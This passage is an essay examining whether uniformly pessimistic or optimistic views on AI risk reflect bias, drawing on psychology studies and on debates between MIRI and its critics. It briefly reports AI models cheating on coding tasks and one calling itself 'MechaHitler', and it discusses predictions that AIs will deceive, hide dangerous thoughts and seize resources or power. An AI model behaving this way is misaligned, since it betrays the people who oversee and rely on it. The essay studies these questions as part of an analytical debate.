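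This result depends on the number of clusters, not their size, because followers who copy a leader add no information. If a third group expected alignment to be hard but trusted governments to coordinate, two of the three clusters would share the pessimists' answer on alignment, but only the pessimists would hold their answer on coordination. A pessimist without other evidence should then be about two-thirds confident in their answer on alignment and one-third confident in their answer on coordination.

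### Whether people think for themselves and beat chance

Hedden suspects that his model is unrealistic in many respects, but he thinks its main conclusion needs only the assumption that a good number of people think for themselves and do better than chance. Both parts of that assumption are doubtful for AI risk.

The first problem is that, as Hedden notes, the cluster around the truth may be neither large nor prominent. Imagine 1,000 people with views on AI risk, of whom 100 think for themselves and 900 follow one of two leaders, 450 each. If the independent thinkers are right 60% of the time, about five of them will be right on all six questions, and about three will share any particular set of answers with one mistake. Nobody could recognise a group of five as the cluster around the truth. The visible camps are the two groups of 450, and each is right on all six questions only if its leader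 is, and the chance of that is less than 5%. Someone in one of these camps has no more reason for confidence than someone outside it.

It would take about 2,900 independent thinkers for the fully correct set of answers to be the most common one 99% of the time. If each thinker had only a 55% chance of being right on each question, it would take about 18,000. It is far from obvious that so many people have worked out their own answers to all six questions.

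The second problem is that independent thinkers may not beat chance on every question. People can check some of their beliefs about how soon AI will outperform them against its measured progress, but they can't check a belief about how bad a catastrophic failure would be until one happens. Doing worse than chance on a single question is enough to move the cluster away from the right answers. If independent thinkers are right 60% of the time on five questions and 40% of the time on the sixth, their most common set of answers will contain a mistake, and adding more people will make that set stand out more.

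On some subjects, many people are wrong in the same direction. Joshi discusses the economist Bryan Caplan's account of how the public systematically disagrees with economists about trade, profits and employment, perhaps because human intuitions about exchange evolved in small groups. Intuitions about minds evolved among other humans and animals, and might mislead people about AI in the same way. It is hard to say whether they would make AI seem too dangerous or too safe.

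Careful people can also err in the same direction, and Dorst's *Rational Polarization* uses a word puzzle to explain one reason. You see a string of letters with gaps and have to judge whether any word fits. If you find one, you know the answer. If you don't, there may be no such word or you may have missed it, so you stay near 50%. You can expect each search to make you more accurate, but you can also predict that over many puzzles your average confidence that a word exists will rise.

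A researcher who spends years looking for ways AI could escape human control may be in a similar position, and so may one who spends years looking for safeguards. Dorst's account is more favorable to both than Joshi's, because each could be reasoning well at every step. But it means that people who think for themselves can still drift predictably in one direction, and Hedden's argument requires their mistakes to be independent.

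### How strong the opinion leaders are

In *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, Elise Woodard accepts Joshi's argument and uses it to criticize people who take their opinions from their party. She argues that if following the party leads to a full set of matching views on unrelated issues, it is probably not a reliable way to find the truth.

She also reviews evidence of how common the habit is. In one study of cases where a person's party and position on an issue conflicted, the person changed position to match the party in 53% of cases and changed party to match the position in only 28%. In another study, people had to recognise unfamiliar shapes and could get help from others. They preferred help from those who shared their politics, even when they could easily see that someone else was more accurate.

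These findings are about ordinary citizens, most of whom have little time for any one issue, and people who study AI for a living may well copy others less. Still, some people who worry about AI openly defend deference. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *ingroup deference*, one commenter suggests deferring to effective altruists because they are by temperament more open to possibilities that sound like science fiction, and such possibilities have increasingly been coming true. If that is correct, their track record is evidence in their favour. But if a shared temperament shaped all their views, agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who formed their opinions independently.

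People can also become followers out of modesty. Traldi's chapter *Polarization as sorting* describes Sally, who belongs to a group that believes a conspiracy theory. As she falls asleep, she thinks of devastating objections to it. In the morning she meets the other believers, decides that it would be arrogant to think she is right and they are all wrong, and drops her objections. If every member did this, an outsider would see complete agreement and could not tell how many had privately found the flaw.

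### What could tell the camps apart

Hedden's figure of 0.5 applies to people who have no evidence about which camp formed around the truth. He suggests several kinds of evidence someone might have.

One sign of whether a camp's members think independently is how many of them differ from its most common set of answers on just one question. If independent thinkers are right 60% of the time, then for every 100 people with the most common set, about 67 will have any given set that differs from it by one answer. If followers copy everything, hardly anyone will have such a set. Real followers probably copy less than that. Hyrum Lewis, defending *The Myth of Left and Right* on the blog Bet On It, thinks conformity of about 85% is enough to explain why political beliefs cluster. If this means that followers copy each answer 85% of the time, then for every 100 people who match the leader exactly,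 about 18 will have any given set that differs by one answer.

A camp with few near misses could consist of followers or of independent experts who are right 85% of the time, since both would produce the same pattern. But if two camps give opposite answers to every question and both have few near misses, at most one of them can consist of such experts.

In Hedden's model, a pessimist who realises that they copied a leader, and who knows of only one other camp, should become nearly certain of the optimists' answers. This is because Hedden assumes that one of the camps formed around the truth. There was no such assumption in the example of the Roman pots, so discovering that the test was useless gave no support to the opposite conclusion. If both camps might consist of followers, a pessimist who admits to copying has much less reason to become an optimist.

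Introspection is also a poor guide. Joshi cites an experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen in which people's attitudes to a policy depended almost entirely on which party supported it. Participants denied that their party's position had influenced them, but thought party positions would influence other people, especially their opponents.

That leaves the direct evidence about AI itself. Hedden thinks it can justify being much more than 50% confident of a disputed answer. Joshi is warier of partisans who respond to his challenge by restating their arguments. He compares them to a father who insists that his two-year-old is the cutest in the world and says "just look at" him. Being convinced by one's own side's arguments doesn't show which camp is right, because people in both camps are convinced. An experimental result that only one camp predicted is much better evidence.

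## How a preferred conclusion shapes separate judgements

Anyone who calls a convergence suspicious assumes that wanting one conclusion can change a person's answers to several separate questions. Jervis thought this was common among policymakers. His *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes officials who believe that the policy they favour beats the alternatives on every count, even when the counts are logically separate, and who therefore never have to decide which goal to sacrifice.

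In 2015, Nebraska legislators overrode their governor's veto of a bill to abolish the death penalty. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto recount in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* that supporters of the bill called the death penalty both immoral and useless against crime, while the governor said it was consistent with both Catholic teaching and public safety. As in Baron's example, neither side saw any conflict between what was moral and what was useful.

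Psychologists have described several ways a preferred conclusion can shape separate judgements, all of which may occur in the same person. People may examine unwelcome arguments more harshly than welcome ones (motivated reasoning), answer different questions by relying on the same feeling (the affect heuristic), or adjust their beliefs until they all fit together (coherence-based reasoning).

### Motivated reasoning

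Motivated reasoning is unconscious bias towards conclusions that are comfortable or useful to the reasoner. Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) defines the motive as any wish, desire or preference about how the reasoning turns out. The preferred conclusion can be bleak, since someone who has publicly predicted a disaster may prefer not to have been wrong.

People who reason this way usually believe they are being fair. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, attribute this to the different standards people apply to claims they like and claims they dislike. People ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and need only some evidence for it, but they ask "Must I believe this?" about a claim they dislike and look for a flaw.

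Dawson and her colleagues tested this with a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which cannot break the rule, and overlook the 7. In a typical study, about 20% get the right answer.

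In the first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University filled in a questionnaire that classified their emotions as strong and changeable or fairly steady. The experimenter then described a made-up hypothesis that everyone in a certain group who had one of these temperaments had died early, and asked the students which two of four cards would test it. Among students who shared the supposedly deadly temperament, 46% chose the right cards, compared with 10% of the others.

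In the second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers". The success rate was 52% among students who faced an unflattering stereotype about their own group and 16% among everyone else. Knowing more about their own group does not explain the difference, because only 14% succeeded when the stereotype about their group was flattering.

The students reasoned better when they wanted the rule to be false. So a person can reach a biased conclusion without making any bad arguments, just by choosing which claims to test properly. Suppose a pessimist reads five arguments on each side of each of the six questions about AI, and every argument has a flaw. She reads only the optimistic arguments closely, and she finds the flaw 60% of the time when she reads closely and 20% of the time when she doesn't. On average, she will be left with four pessimistic arguments and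 two optimistic ones on each question. All her objections are correct, but her answers will tend to be pessimistic on all six questions. An optimist with the same reading list could reach the opposite answers in the same way.

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found this kind of unequal scrutiny when people read real political arguments. In two experiments, a total of 262 students at Stony Brook University rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The arguments came from political parties and campaign groups, and the two sides' arguments were about equally strong, judging by the average ratings. Taber and Lodge told the students to set their feelings aside and be as objective as possible.

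Students with strong opinions, and those who knew most about politics, generally rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. They also took 25–50% longer to read arguments they disagreed with. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked students to write down their thoughts about some of the arguments. Students wrote down more thoughts about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of those thoughts were criticisms.

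The students were also selective about what they read. In another part of the experiments, they could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, knowing which organisation each came from. The most knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. For example, knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened an average of six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

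The most biased students held more extreme opinions afterwards, even when they had read equal numbers of arguments from each side. The least biased students did not become more extreme.

Taber and Lodge thought that knowledgeable people were more biased because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked. If so, experts on AI might be especially prone to bias. But in a 2026 review of the evidence, Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before turning to AI alignment, says that findings of greater bias among experts have not held up in later studies. He also finds that expertise does not usually make people less biased.

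### The affect heuristic

Someone can also answer several questions from one feeling, without comparing arguments. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) propose in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people often judge a thing by their overall feeling about it, because this is easier than weighing its advantages and drawbacks. If they use the same feeling to judge both risk and benefit, they will see technologies they like as safe and useful, and those they dislike as dangerous and useless.

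Riskier activities probably tend to have greater benefits, because societies rarely tolerate something that is very dangerous and does little good. But people usually judge riskier activities to be less beneficial.

In the first of two experiments, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and solar power. About half the students had only five seconds for each rating, which left them little time for analysis. For a given item, students who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for those without a time limit. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 for the hurried students and close to zero for the rest.

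The second experiment tested more directly whether a change in one judgement causes a change in the other. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short passage about only the risks or only the benefits of each technology and rated it again. A passage about the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. The passage also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it contained no information about benefits.

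The passages changed the rating they were meant to change only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%. Feelings may not explain all of the effect, because the students rated how beneficial each technology was "to US society as a whole", and some may have taken this to mean its benefits minus its harms. But the basic pattern seems reliable, since *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a later replication, found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and benefits in two more studies.

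The affect heuristic could explain some one-sided views about AI, but it does not fit the uniformly pessimistic answers very well. People who simply disliked AI would probably think it both dangerous and not very useful. But someone who gives the pessimistic answer to all six questions thinks AI will outperform people at most work within a few years, and many pessimists also think it would be enormously useful if they could trust it. General gloom about the future would fit these answers better than dislike of AI. Heninger suspected the climate experts of similar gloom.

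### Coherence-based reasoning

Liu and colleagues describe how a person's beliefs, feelings and goals influence one another and gradually shift until they fit together. Some of these shifts are sensible, as when someone revises a general view to fit new facts, but in others the person changes their beliefs about the facts to fit the general view.

Suppose a woman has good evidence that alignment is hard but is undecided about the other five questions. Her picture of the future fits slightly better with governments failing to coordinate than with them succeeding, so she leans towards expecting failure. After two gloomy answers, she finds it more natural to think that warnings will come too late. Eventually she may cite government failure and late warnings as further reasons to expect a catastrophe, although she never had separate evidence for either. This can happen even if she does not want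 a catastrophe. An optimist could start from one encouraging result about alignment and become steadily more optimistic in the same way.

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, looked for this kind of adjustment between moral and factual beliefs. In one study, described in Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, 1,567 visitors to a research website answered questions about capital punishment, the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research, and teaching teenagers to use condoms. They rated how wrong each practice would be even if it worked, then judged its likely benefits and drawbacks.

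The more strongly people felt that condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less effective they thought condoms were, and the more likely they were to think that promoting condoms encourages teenagers to have sex. The same pattern held for the other three issues. The link between moral and factual beliefs was stronger among people who had strong moral convictions and considered themselves well informed.

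A survey like this cannot show which belief came first. Some people may have decided that capital punishment was wrong because they already thought it did no good, even though they were asked to set its effects aside. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which people read an essay arguing that capital punishment was either inherently right or inherently wrong, with no mention of deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other practical effect. Even so, people who read that it was wrong became more likely to think that innocent people would be executed and that executions would not prevent crime. Those who read the other essay changed their factual beliefs in the opposite direction.

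Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to the many-questions form of suspicious convergence, because changing one belief shifted several others that it had no bearing on. It is less clear how far the result applies to AI. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto argue in *What Is Right Is Right* that people first come to see an issue as moral, then construct factual-looking justifications for their moral views. Few people have moral feelings about how suddenly AI will improve. But someone who thinks it is wrong to build a machine that could replace humanity, however safe it is, might come to overestimate how hard alignment is, and someone who thinks it is wrong to delay cures for diseases might come to underestimate it.

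### How small biases could compound

Most biases that psychologists measure are fairly small. Herd estimates, for example, that people typically rate welcome evidence about 8–16% more highly than unwelcome evidence. But he argues that small biases can compound when people think about AI, because they reason in stages and each stage builds on the last. They frame a question, choose which evidence to look at, judge how good it is, and remember some of it. They also rely on people they trust, who have been through the same stages with biases of their own.

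Herd thinks AI is an especially bad subject in this respect, because researchers get so little feedback. He cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts can trust their intuition only in fields with stable patterns, plenty of practice, and quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters have all of these. Researchers who predict how a superhuman AI will behave may have to wait years to find out whether they were right.

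To illustrate how the biases might compound, Herd assigns each stage a factor that multiplies the odds of the favoured answer. One of his imaginary reasoners takes care to read both sides but is less careful about other biases. This person's factors are 1.25 for framing, 1.10 for choosing evidence, 1.12 for evaluating it and 1.10 for remembering it, which multiply to about 1.7. Including the same biases in the people this person trusts raises the total to about 2.9. Herd then lowers it to 2.3 because the biases will not all favour the same answer.

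The table gives his estimates for four kinds of reasoner. In each case the evidence is evenly balanced, so an unbiased person would be 50% confident.

| Kind of reasoner | Herd's estimate of how much bias multiplies the odds | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very careful about every kind of bias | 1.4 | 58% |
| Careful to read both sides, but less careful otherwise | 2.3 | 69% |
| Typical participant in a psychology study | 6.6 | 86% |
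| Strongly motivated and in an echo chamber | 45 | 97% |

Even the shift in the second row would greatly change someone's overall view. If their confidence in each of six independent pessimistic answers rose from 50% to 69%, their probability that all six were right would rise from less than 2% to about 11%.

Herd stresses that these are very rough estimates. No study has measured how the biases combine, and he had to guess the figures for framing and most of those for social influence. Some of the figures also measure different things. For the typical participant, he uses a factor of 1.9 for choosing evidence, because a review of earlier studies found that people were nearly twice as likely to choose welcome evidence as unwelcome. But reading twice as many articles on one side does not necessarily double the odds. If each article multiplies the odds by 1.2 toward the side it supports, reading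 six articles for a conclusion and three against it multiplies the odds by 1.7, while twelve for and six against multiplies them by 3. A reader who knows that most of the articles came from one side can also allow for the imbalance.

Biases at successive stages plausibly reinforce each other, but Herd's totals could be far too high or too low, and they don't show which side of the AI debate is more biased. He thinks both sides have careful reasoners, who are usually not at the extremes because they remain unsure whether their own understanding of the problem is right.

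### Why an unbiased person might give the same answers

People can also judge evidence differently because they started with different beliefs. Imagine that a pessimist and an optimist read a study which concludes that clear warnings will come before any AI catastrophe. Before reading it, the pessimist thought there was a 20% chance of such warnings, and the optimist thought there was an 80% chance. Both gave the study a 50% chance of being sound, in which case its conclusion is correct, and a 50% chance of being worthless, in which case its conclusion is no better than a coin toss.

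By Bayes' rule, the pessimist should now think the study has a 29% chance of being sound, while the optimist should think it has a 62% chance. They disagree about its quality, as Taber and Lodge's students disagreed about the arguments. But neither is biased, because an unexpected result is a good reason to suspect that a study is flawed. Taber and Lodge acknowledge that, on one view, what they call bias is reasonable scepticism.

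The political scientist Andrew Little shows how general this problem is in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). Researchers usually cannot observe people's motives directly, so they rely on a proxy, such as party support. They often do not know what people believed beforehand either. Little proves that, under these conditions, an unbiased reasoner with different prior beliefs could always express exactly the same beliefs as a motivated one, so the beliefs alone cannot show whether someone is biased.

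The AI debate usually meets both of Little's conditions. A job at an AI company, or membership in a group that worries about AI, is only a proxy for what someone wants to be true. Few people wrote down their answers to all six questions before they took the job or joined the group.

Some experiments separate motives from prior beliefs by assigning the motive at random. Dawson and colleagues randomly assigned each student a hypothesis to test in their first experiment, so differences in prior beliefs are unlikely to explain why the threatened students did so much better. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) gave people a personality test and told them, at random, that they matched the national character of a particular country. According to Herd's review, even this slight attachment had a small effect on their judgements. Celniker and Ditto (2024) instead measured people's prior beliefs separately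 from their preferences, and found that both affected how highly people rated the methods of scientific studies. Herd concludes that motivated reasoning probably accounts for a good part of the bias that psychologists have found, but not all of it.

Nobody can randomly assign AI researchers to hope that AI is dangerous, so it is much harder to show that any particular researcher is biased. But Herd does not think different priors fully excuse them. He finds it odd to call people's reasoning fully rational if two equally intelligent people can disagree because of which evidence and friends they happened to encounter first.

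Little's proof also does not show how common the necessary priors are. An unbiased person could give six pessimistic answers because their priors favoured pessimism on all six questions. But if the questions are independent and the evidence on each is balanced, it would be quite a coincidence for all those priors to favour the same side.

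## Pessimists whose every answer points to catastrophe

The pessimists who come closest to giving the gloomy answer to all six questions work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped found in 2000. In 2025, MIRI published *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger of AI. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it, and Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, reviewed it. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar case that year in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

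| Question | MIRI's answer |
|---|---|
| How soon? | Possibly within a year or two, and probably within two decades |
| How suddenly? | AI that matches people across the board will probably far surpass them soon afterwards |
| How hard to make it do what is intended? | So hard that it could easily take several generations of researchers |
| Do warnings come in time? | Developers have no reliable way to spot early signs, and clear evidence of danger might not make governments act |
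| Do governments and companies coordinate? | Not on the present course, though a worldwide ban could still prevent the catastrophe |
| How bad is a failure? | Everyone dies |

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

*The Problem* also considers several ways to avoid catastrophe and rejects them all. Better tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings would not be enough. An AI buried underground and cut off from the outside world would be safe but useless. A superintelligent AI would see through attempts to deceive it, and it would not keep people to trade with, just as people did not keep their workhorses once they had cars. Even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail, because too few experts can tell a good solution from a fatal one. MIRI then lists four common mistakes in thinking about AI, such as underestimating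 exponential growth. All four make people underestimate the danger, though presumably some people also make mistakes that lead them to overestimate it.

A critic can fairly ask why nothing on this list looked promising. Whether an AI would trade with people is mainly a question of economics, while the crash programme depends on how well institutions can pick experts. An unbiased investigator might expect good news from at least one of these separate inquiries.

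Part of the explanation is that MIRI wrote *The Problem* to persuade, and people who want to persuade leave out doubts they would admit in conversation. *The Problem* is also more hopeful about coordination than about the other questions, since it says a ban would work. A cynic could point out that MIRI needs that answer because it campaigns for a ban, but anyone who honestly reached the other five answers would also campaign for whatever still offered hope.

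*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from April 2023, gives ten reasons for pessimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human range of abilities. It also responds to an imagined critic who makes a charge very like suspicious convergence, that when nearly all the good arguments favour one side, a single unnoticed error may have corrupted many of them at once. The essay replies that the danger is simple: AI will far exceed human scientific ability, nobody is on track to know how to aim it, and an AI with the wrong aims will tend to seize resources. It also cites Soares's view that many different paths lead to disaster. A simple argument has fewer places for a mistake. But if the case depends on three claims, the ten reasons support it less than ten independent reasons would, because an error in one claim would undermine several of them.

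### Forces of unknown strength

A person can reach six gloomy answers by making the same mistake each time. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace looks for gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. The argument relies on several pressures: companies will want AIs that pursue goals, training may produce such AIs by accident, and an AI that pursues goals a little may come to pursue them more strongly. Grace observes that people tend to treat such a pressure as arbitrarily strong once they have identified it. But its strength matters, just as someone buying a house beside an eroding riverbank needs to know whether the house will fall in three years or thirty thousand.

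The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the same point to the desire for power. An AI might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. States want power too, but they don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries.

Grace's point could explain one-sided answers even in someone with no wish to be gloomy. If you consider each question only by looking for something that pushes towards disaster, you will nearly always find something. An optimist can just as easily do the opposite, for example by concluding that companies will make AI safe because they lose customers when their products misbehave, without asking how strong that incentive is.

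Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slight change to the argument removes them. One such change appeals to what people want AI to do. Some of these tasks are very hard, so developers will keep building more capable AIs until one can do them. At some point the tasks will be harder than overpowering humanity. If so, the present strength of the pressure matters less, because developers will keep adding to it.

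Violet Hour, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that tasks can be ranked so neatly by difficulty. An AI might do something no person could and still be unable to defeat humanity. Jenner's reply also supports the claim that AI will be powerful more than the claim that it will be indifferent to people. Developers have strong incentives to make AI more capable, but none to stop it caring about human survival. How much it would care is still a question about the strength of a force.

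### Who stays to argue

The forecaster Nuño Sempere is more worried about which arguments people develop. A small, clever community has spent years producing arguments that AI will be disastrous, and he thinks no community has put the same effort into looking for counterarguments.

Suppose 1,000 able people hear the case for pessimism and 900 find it far-fetched. Most of the 900 will go back to their own work instead of spending ten years on a rebuttal. The other 100 may make the subject their career, and in time will have an answer to every common objection. Each newcomer who raises an objection then gets a polished reply, so the pessimists seem to win every exchange.

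A member of Sempere's forecasting group compares the AI risk debate to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith greatly outnumber full-time opponents and have a rebuttal ready for most objections. The forecaster adds that defenders of evolution once built up a similar stock of replies to creationists, and they were right. So the imbalance doesn't show that the better-prepared side is wrong, but it does make winning debates weaker evidence that the side is right than it might seem.

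Sempere also describes social pressure. His friends expected him to accept Soares's argument that breaking the case for catastrophe into steps gives estimates that are too low, but he would have preferred to weigh it alongside other considerations. He noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. After taking part in a rationality camp for young people, he thought that you can persuade people of many strange ideas, true or not, if you remove them from their normal lives for long enough.

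Sempere acknowledges that this evidence is mostly personal. He was reacting to views he encountered between 2016 and 2019, and he allows that nobody may hold them any more. He puts the chance of doom at around 10%, so he does not dismiss the danger.

Unlike the biases that psychologists study, selection can make a community one-sided even if each member reasons well. An outsider should therefore be less impressed by how many pessimists there are and how well they argue. Selection is a weaker objection to a pessimist who has looked for the best case on the other side, although that search can't find arguments that no one has worked out.

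### Whether any observation could count against the theory

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more serious accusation in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. Barnett says he is one of very few people who have studied the arguments for AI risk closely and still chosen to speed AI up, which fits Sempere's account of who stays to argue.

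Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AIs trained with anything like present methods will end up with preferences alien to ours, and that powerful ones will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and his co-authors think such a theory should predict something about the AIs people already use. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that good behavior from those AIs is very little evidence, because companies trained them to seem friendly, while they count bad behavior as a sign of alien drives. Their examples of bad behavior include a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and another that called itself "MechaHitler".

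Barnett and colleagues argue that these failings are human ones, noting that Hitler was human. They compare distrusting friendly AIs to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. They conclude that the theory explains observations only after the fact. If they are right, every future observation will seem to agree with the pessimists' six answers, which is a bigger problem than the answers happening to agree with each other.

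Some of the reasoning that critics of pessimists object to is reasonable. Suppose an AI with alien values would behave well in 90% of tests, and an AI with good values in 99%. One good result then barely helps to tell them apart, while a bad result is ten times as likely to come from the alien AI. So a pessimist can give little weight to good behaviour and still worry about bad behaviour without being inconsistent.

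But good results accumulate, and if the tests are independent, about 24 of them cancel out one bad one. A pessimist may fairly object that the tests are not independent, because an AI that has learned to act friendly will do so every time. Pessimists still need to say in advance how much bad behaviour their theory predicts, and Barnett and his co-authors find no such prediction in the book.

*The Problem* does better here because it makes predictions that researchers can check on AIs too weak to be a threat. MIRI expects AIs to act more as if they have goals as they get better at long tasks, and expects deception to become a more serious problem as they become more capable. However, MIRI also warns that training an AI not to have dangerous thoughts may only hide those thoughts. Finding more deception would therefore confirm the prediction, but finding less might not count against it, because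 the AI could be hiding it. Good inspection tools could show whether it is, but MIRI thinks the field still knows very little about what goes on inside AIs.

Another reply is that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting how it will happen. Anyone who plays the chess program Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing its next move. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* quotes a listener to a four-hour interview with Yudkowsky, who thought this explained why Yudkowsky would not predict the intermediate steps. The comparison is a good reason not to demand a detailed story. But people are sure about Stockfish because they have seen it win many games, and nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a superintelligent AI.

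Barnett and his co-authors' own forecast is also hard to test in advance. They expect people to make AI safe as they made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, noticing problems and fixing them. They also expect AIs to spend a long time in a position like Microsoft's, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. Releasing and fixing did make OpenAI's language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. MIRI replies that you learn little about whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. GPT-5 and its predecessors had no real chance of taking over, so the experience with them can't show that the method would still work on an AI that did. The accusation of unfalsifiability is strongest against MIRI's claims about what happens once AIs have that chance.

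### What a pessimist might want to believe

Oliver loved opera from the start, but nobody wants humanity to go extinct, and pessimists often say they would be hugely relieved to be wrong.

Violet Hour points out that a pessimist can be wrong in two ways. Suppose she has predicted disaster for ten years, and an unexpected discovery then makes AI safe. Her forecast was reasonable when she made it, so she can simply celebrate. Suppose instead that someone finds a basic error in the argument she has relied on from the beginning. AI is just as safe, but she and the people she most admires have spent ten years on a mistake. If she thinks of herself as a careful reasoner, this will be much harder to accept. She may sincerely want a good outcome and still resist the arguments that one is likely.

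This makes identity a believable motive for holding on to pessimism, though not for adopting it. An optimist who has spent ten years dismissing the danger has the same kind of motive to stay optimistic. Violet Hour does not claim that pessimists are more likely than other people to reason badly.

A pessimist might also want vindication. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In November 2026, he and his colleagues decided that something like this would probably begin in 2027 after all. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said he felt fear, sadness and anger. This is weak evidence either way, because few people would say publicly that they were pleased.

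His earlier behaviour is more informative. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that at the end of 2025 his median date for AI to automate coding was late 2029, whereas the scenario had put this in 2027. Someone who mainly wanted vindication would have been slow to publish a forecast that made the title of his best-known work look wrong.

Group loyalty is harder to dismiss. Barnett thinks that peers influence people's views on AI far more than money does, and points to the many billionaires who call for higher taxes. One person's opinion is very unlikely to change tax policy, so expressing it costs a billionaire almost nothing. Similarly, a junior researcher who decides that alignment is easy will have no noticeable effect on whether AI kills everyone, but may well lose the respect of friends and colleagues who expect it to. This social pressure could affect people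 who have no reputation or large salary to protect, and it fits what Sempere saw. It better explains why members of a group keep agreeing than how the group became pessimistic.

### What MIRI pays

Income is the motive that critics can check most easily. In the discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that people who run an AI company have a strong motive to think AI is safe. Another replied that the accusation also applies to pessimists, because MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and they would probably lose that income if they announced that the risk was low.

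Those figures are about right. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, lists $599,970 for Yudkowsky and $236,614 for Soares. MIRI's board approved the salaries after comparing them with industry pay, and members with a conflict of interest did not vote.

The timing of MIRI's salaries matters more than their size. Civic Intelligence's page *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which collects figures from tax filings, shows that MIRI paid him $103,120 in 2014 and $188,233 in 2022. His pay tripled to $573,477 in 2023. By then he had been warning about AI for about twenty years, and MIRI had already begun telling the public that alignment research would not be finished in time. The site's page *Nate Soares* lists his pay for 2015 as $66,250. One commenter noted that Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could easily earn more by returning to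 industry.

The hope of a high salary therefore poorly explains how either man became a pessimist, but it could still make pessimism harder for them to give up. In 2024, MIRI received $1.5 million and spent $6.5 million, though it ended the year with $15.2 million in net assets. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names only twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000, so losing the confidence of a few people could hurt MIRI badly.

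Yudkowsky replied that he has already risked this. In 2001, he told his main funder, who was paying for an attempt to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, that alignment might need work first. He also received a gift of cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly meant to give him enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. Barnett himself finds the claim that money influences Yudkowsky's views "very weak".

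Some commenters thought that becoming a pessimist usually means giving up money, since AI companies pay so well. Another pointed out that this is true only of people those companies would hire. For a junior researcher whose alternative is a university post, a job at an AI safety nonprofit may be a large pay rise. So the income motive may be stronger for some of the movement's lesser-known members than for its leaders.

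### Conclusions that went against their tastes

Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2001 illustrates a broader reply to the charge. Many pessimists love technology, and some once hoped to build AI themselves. They expect that a superintelligent AI with good values could cure diseases and perhaps end involuntary death, so they have a strong motive to overrate any argument that superintelligent AI would be safe. In its tax filing for 2024, MIRI still states that one of its purposes is to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals", if that becomes necessary.

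One reply is that some pessimists were keen to build AI before they concluded it was dangerous. This is a good reply for those people, because a wine merchant who concludes that wine is poisonous deserves more attention than a teetotaller who does. But it only concerns what they wanted when they changed their minds. Someone who then spends twenty years giving talks on the dangers of AI will have acquired new motives for believing in them. The reply also doesn't help people who joined the movement later and were never keen to build AI.

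Yudkowsky says he has sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice. The second change came in the early 2020s, when he announced that technical alignment work would not be finished in time and MIRI turned mostly to warning the world. This meant admitting that his institute's main project was failing, which few founders would do. But both changes were toward greater pessimism. They show that he will upset a donor or abandon a plan when he thinks the argument requires it, but not that he would be equally ready to accept good news.

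### Disagreement among pessimists

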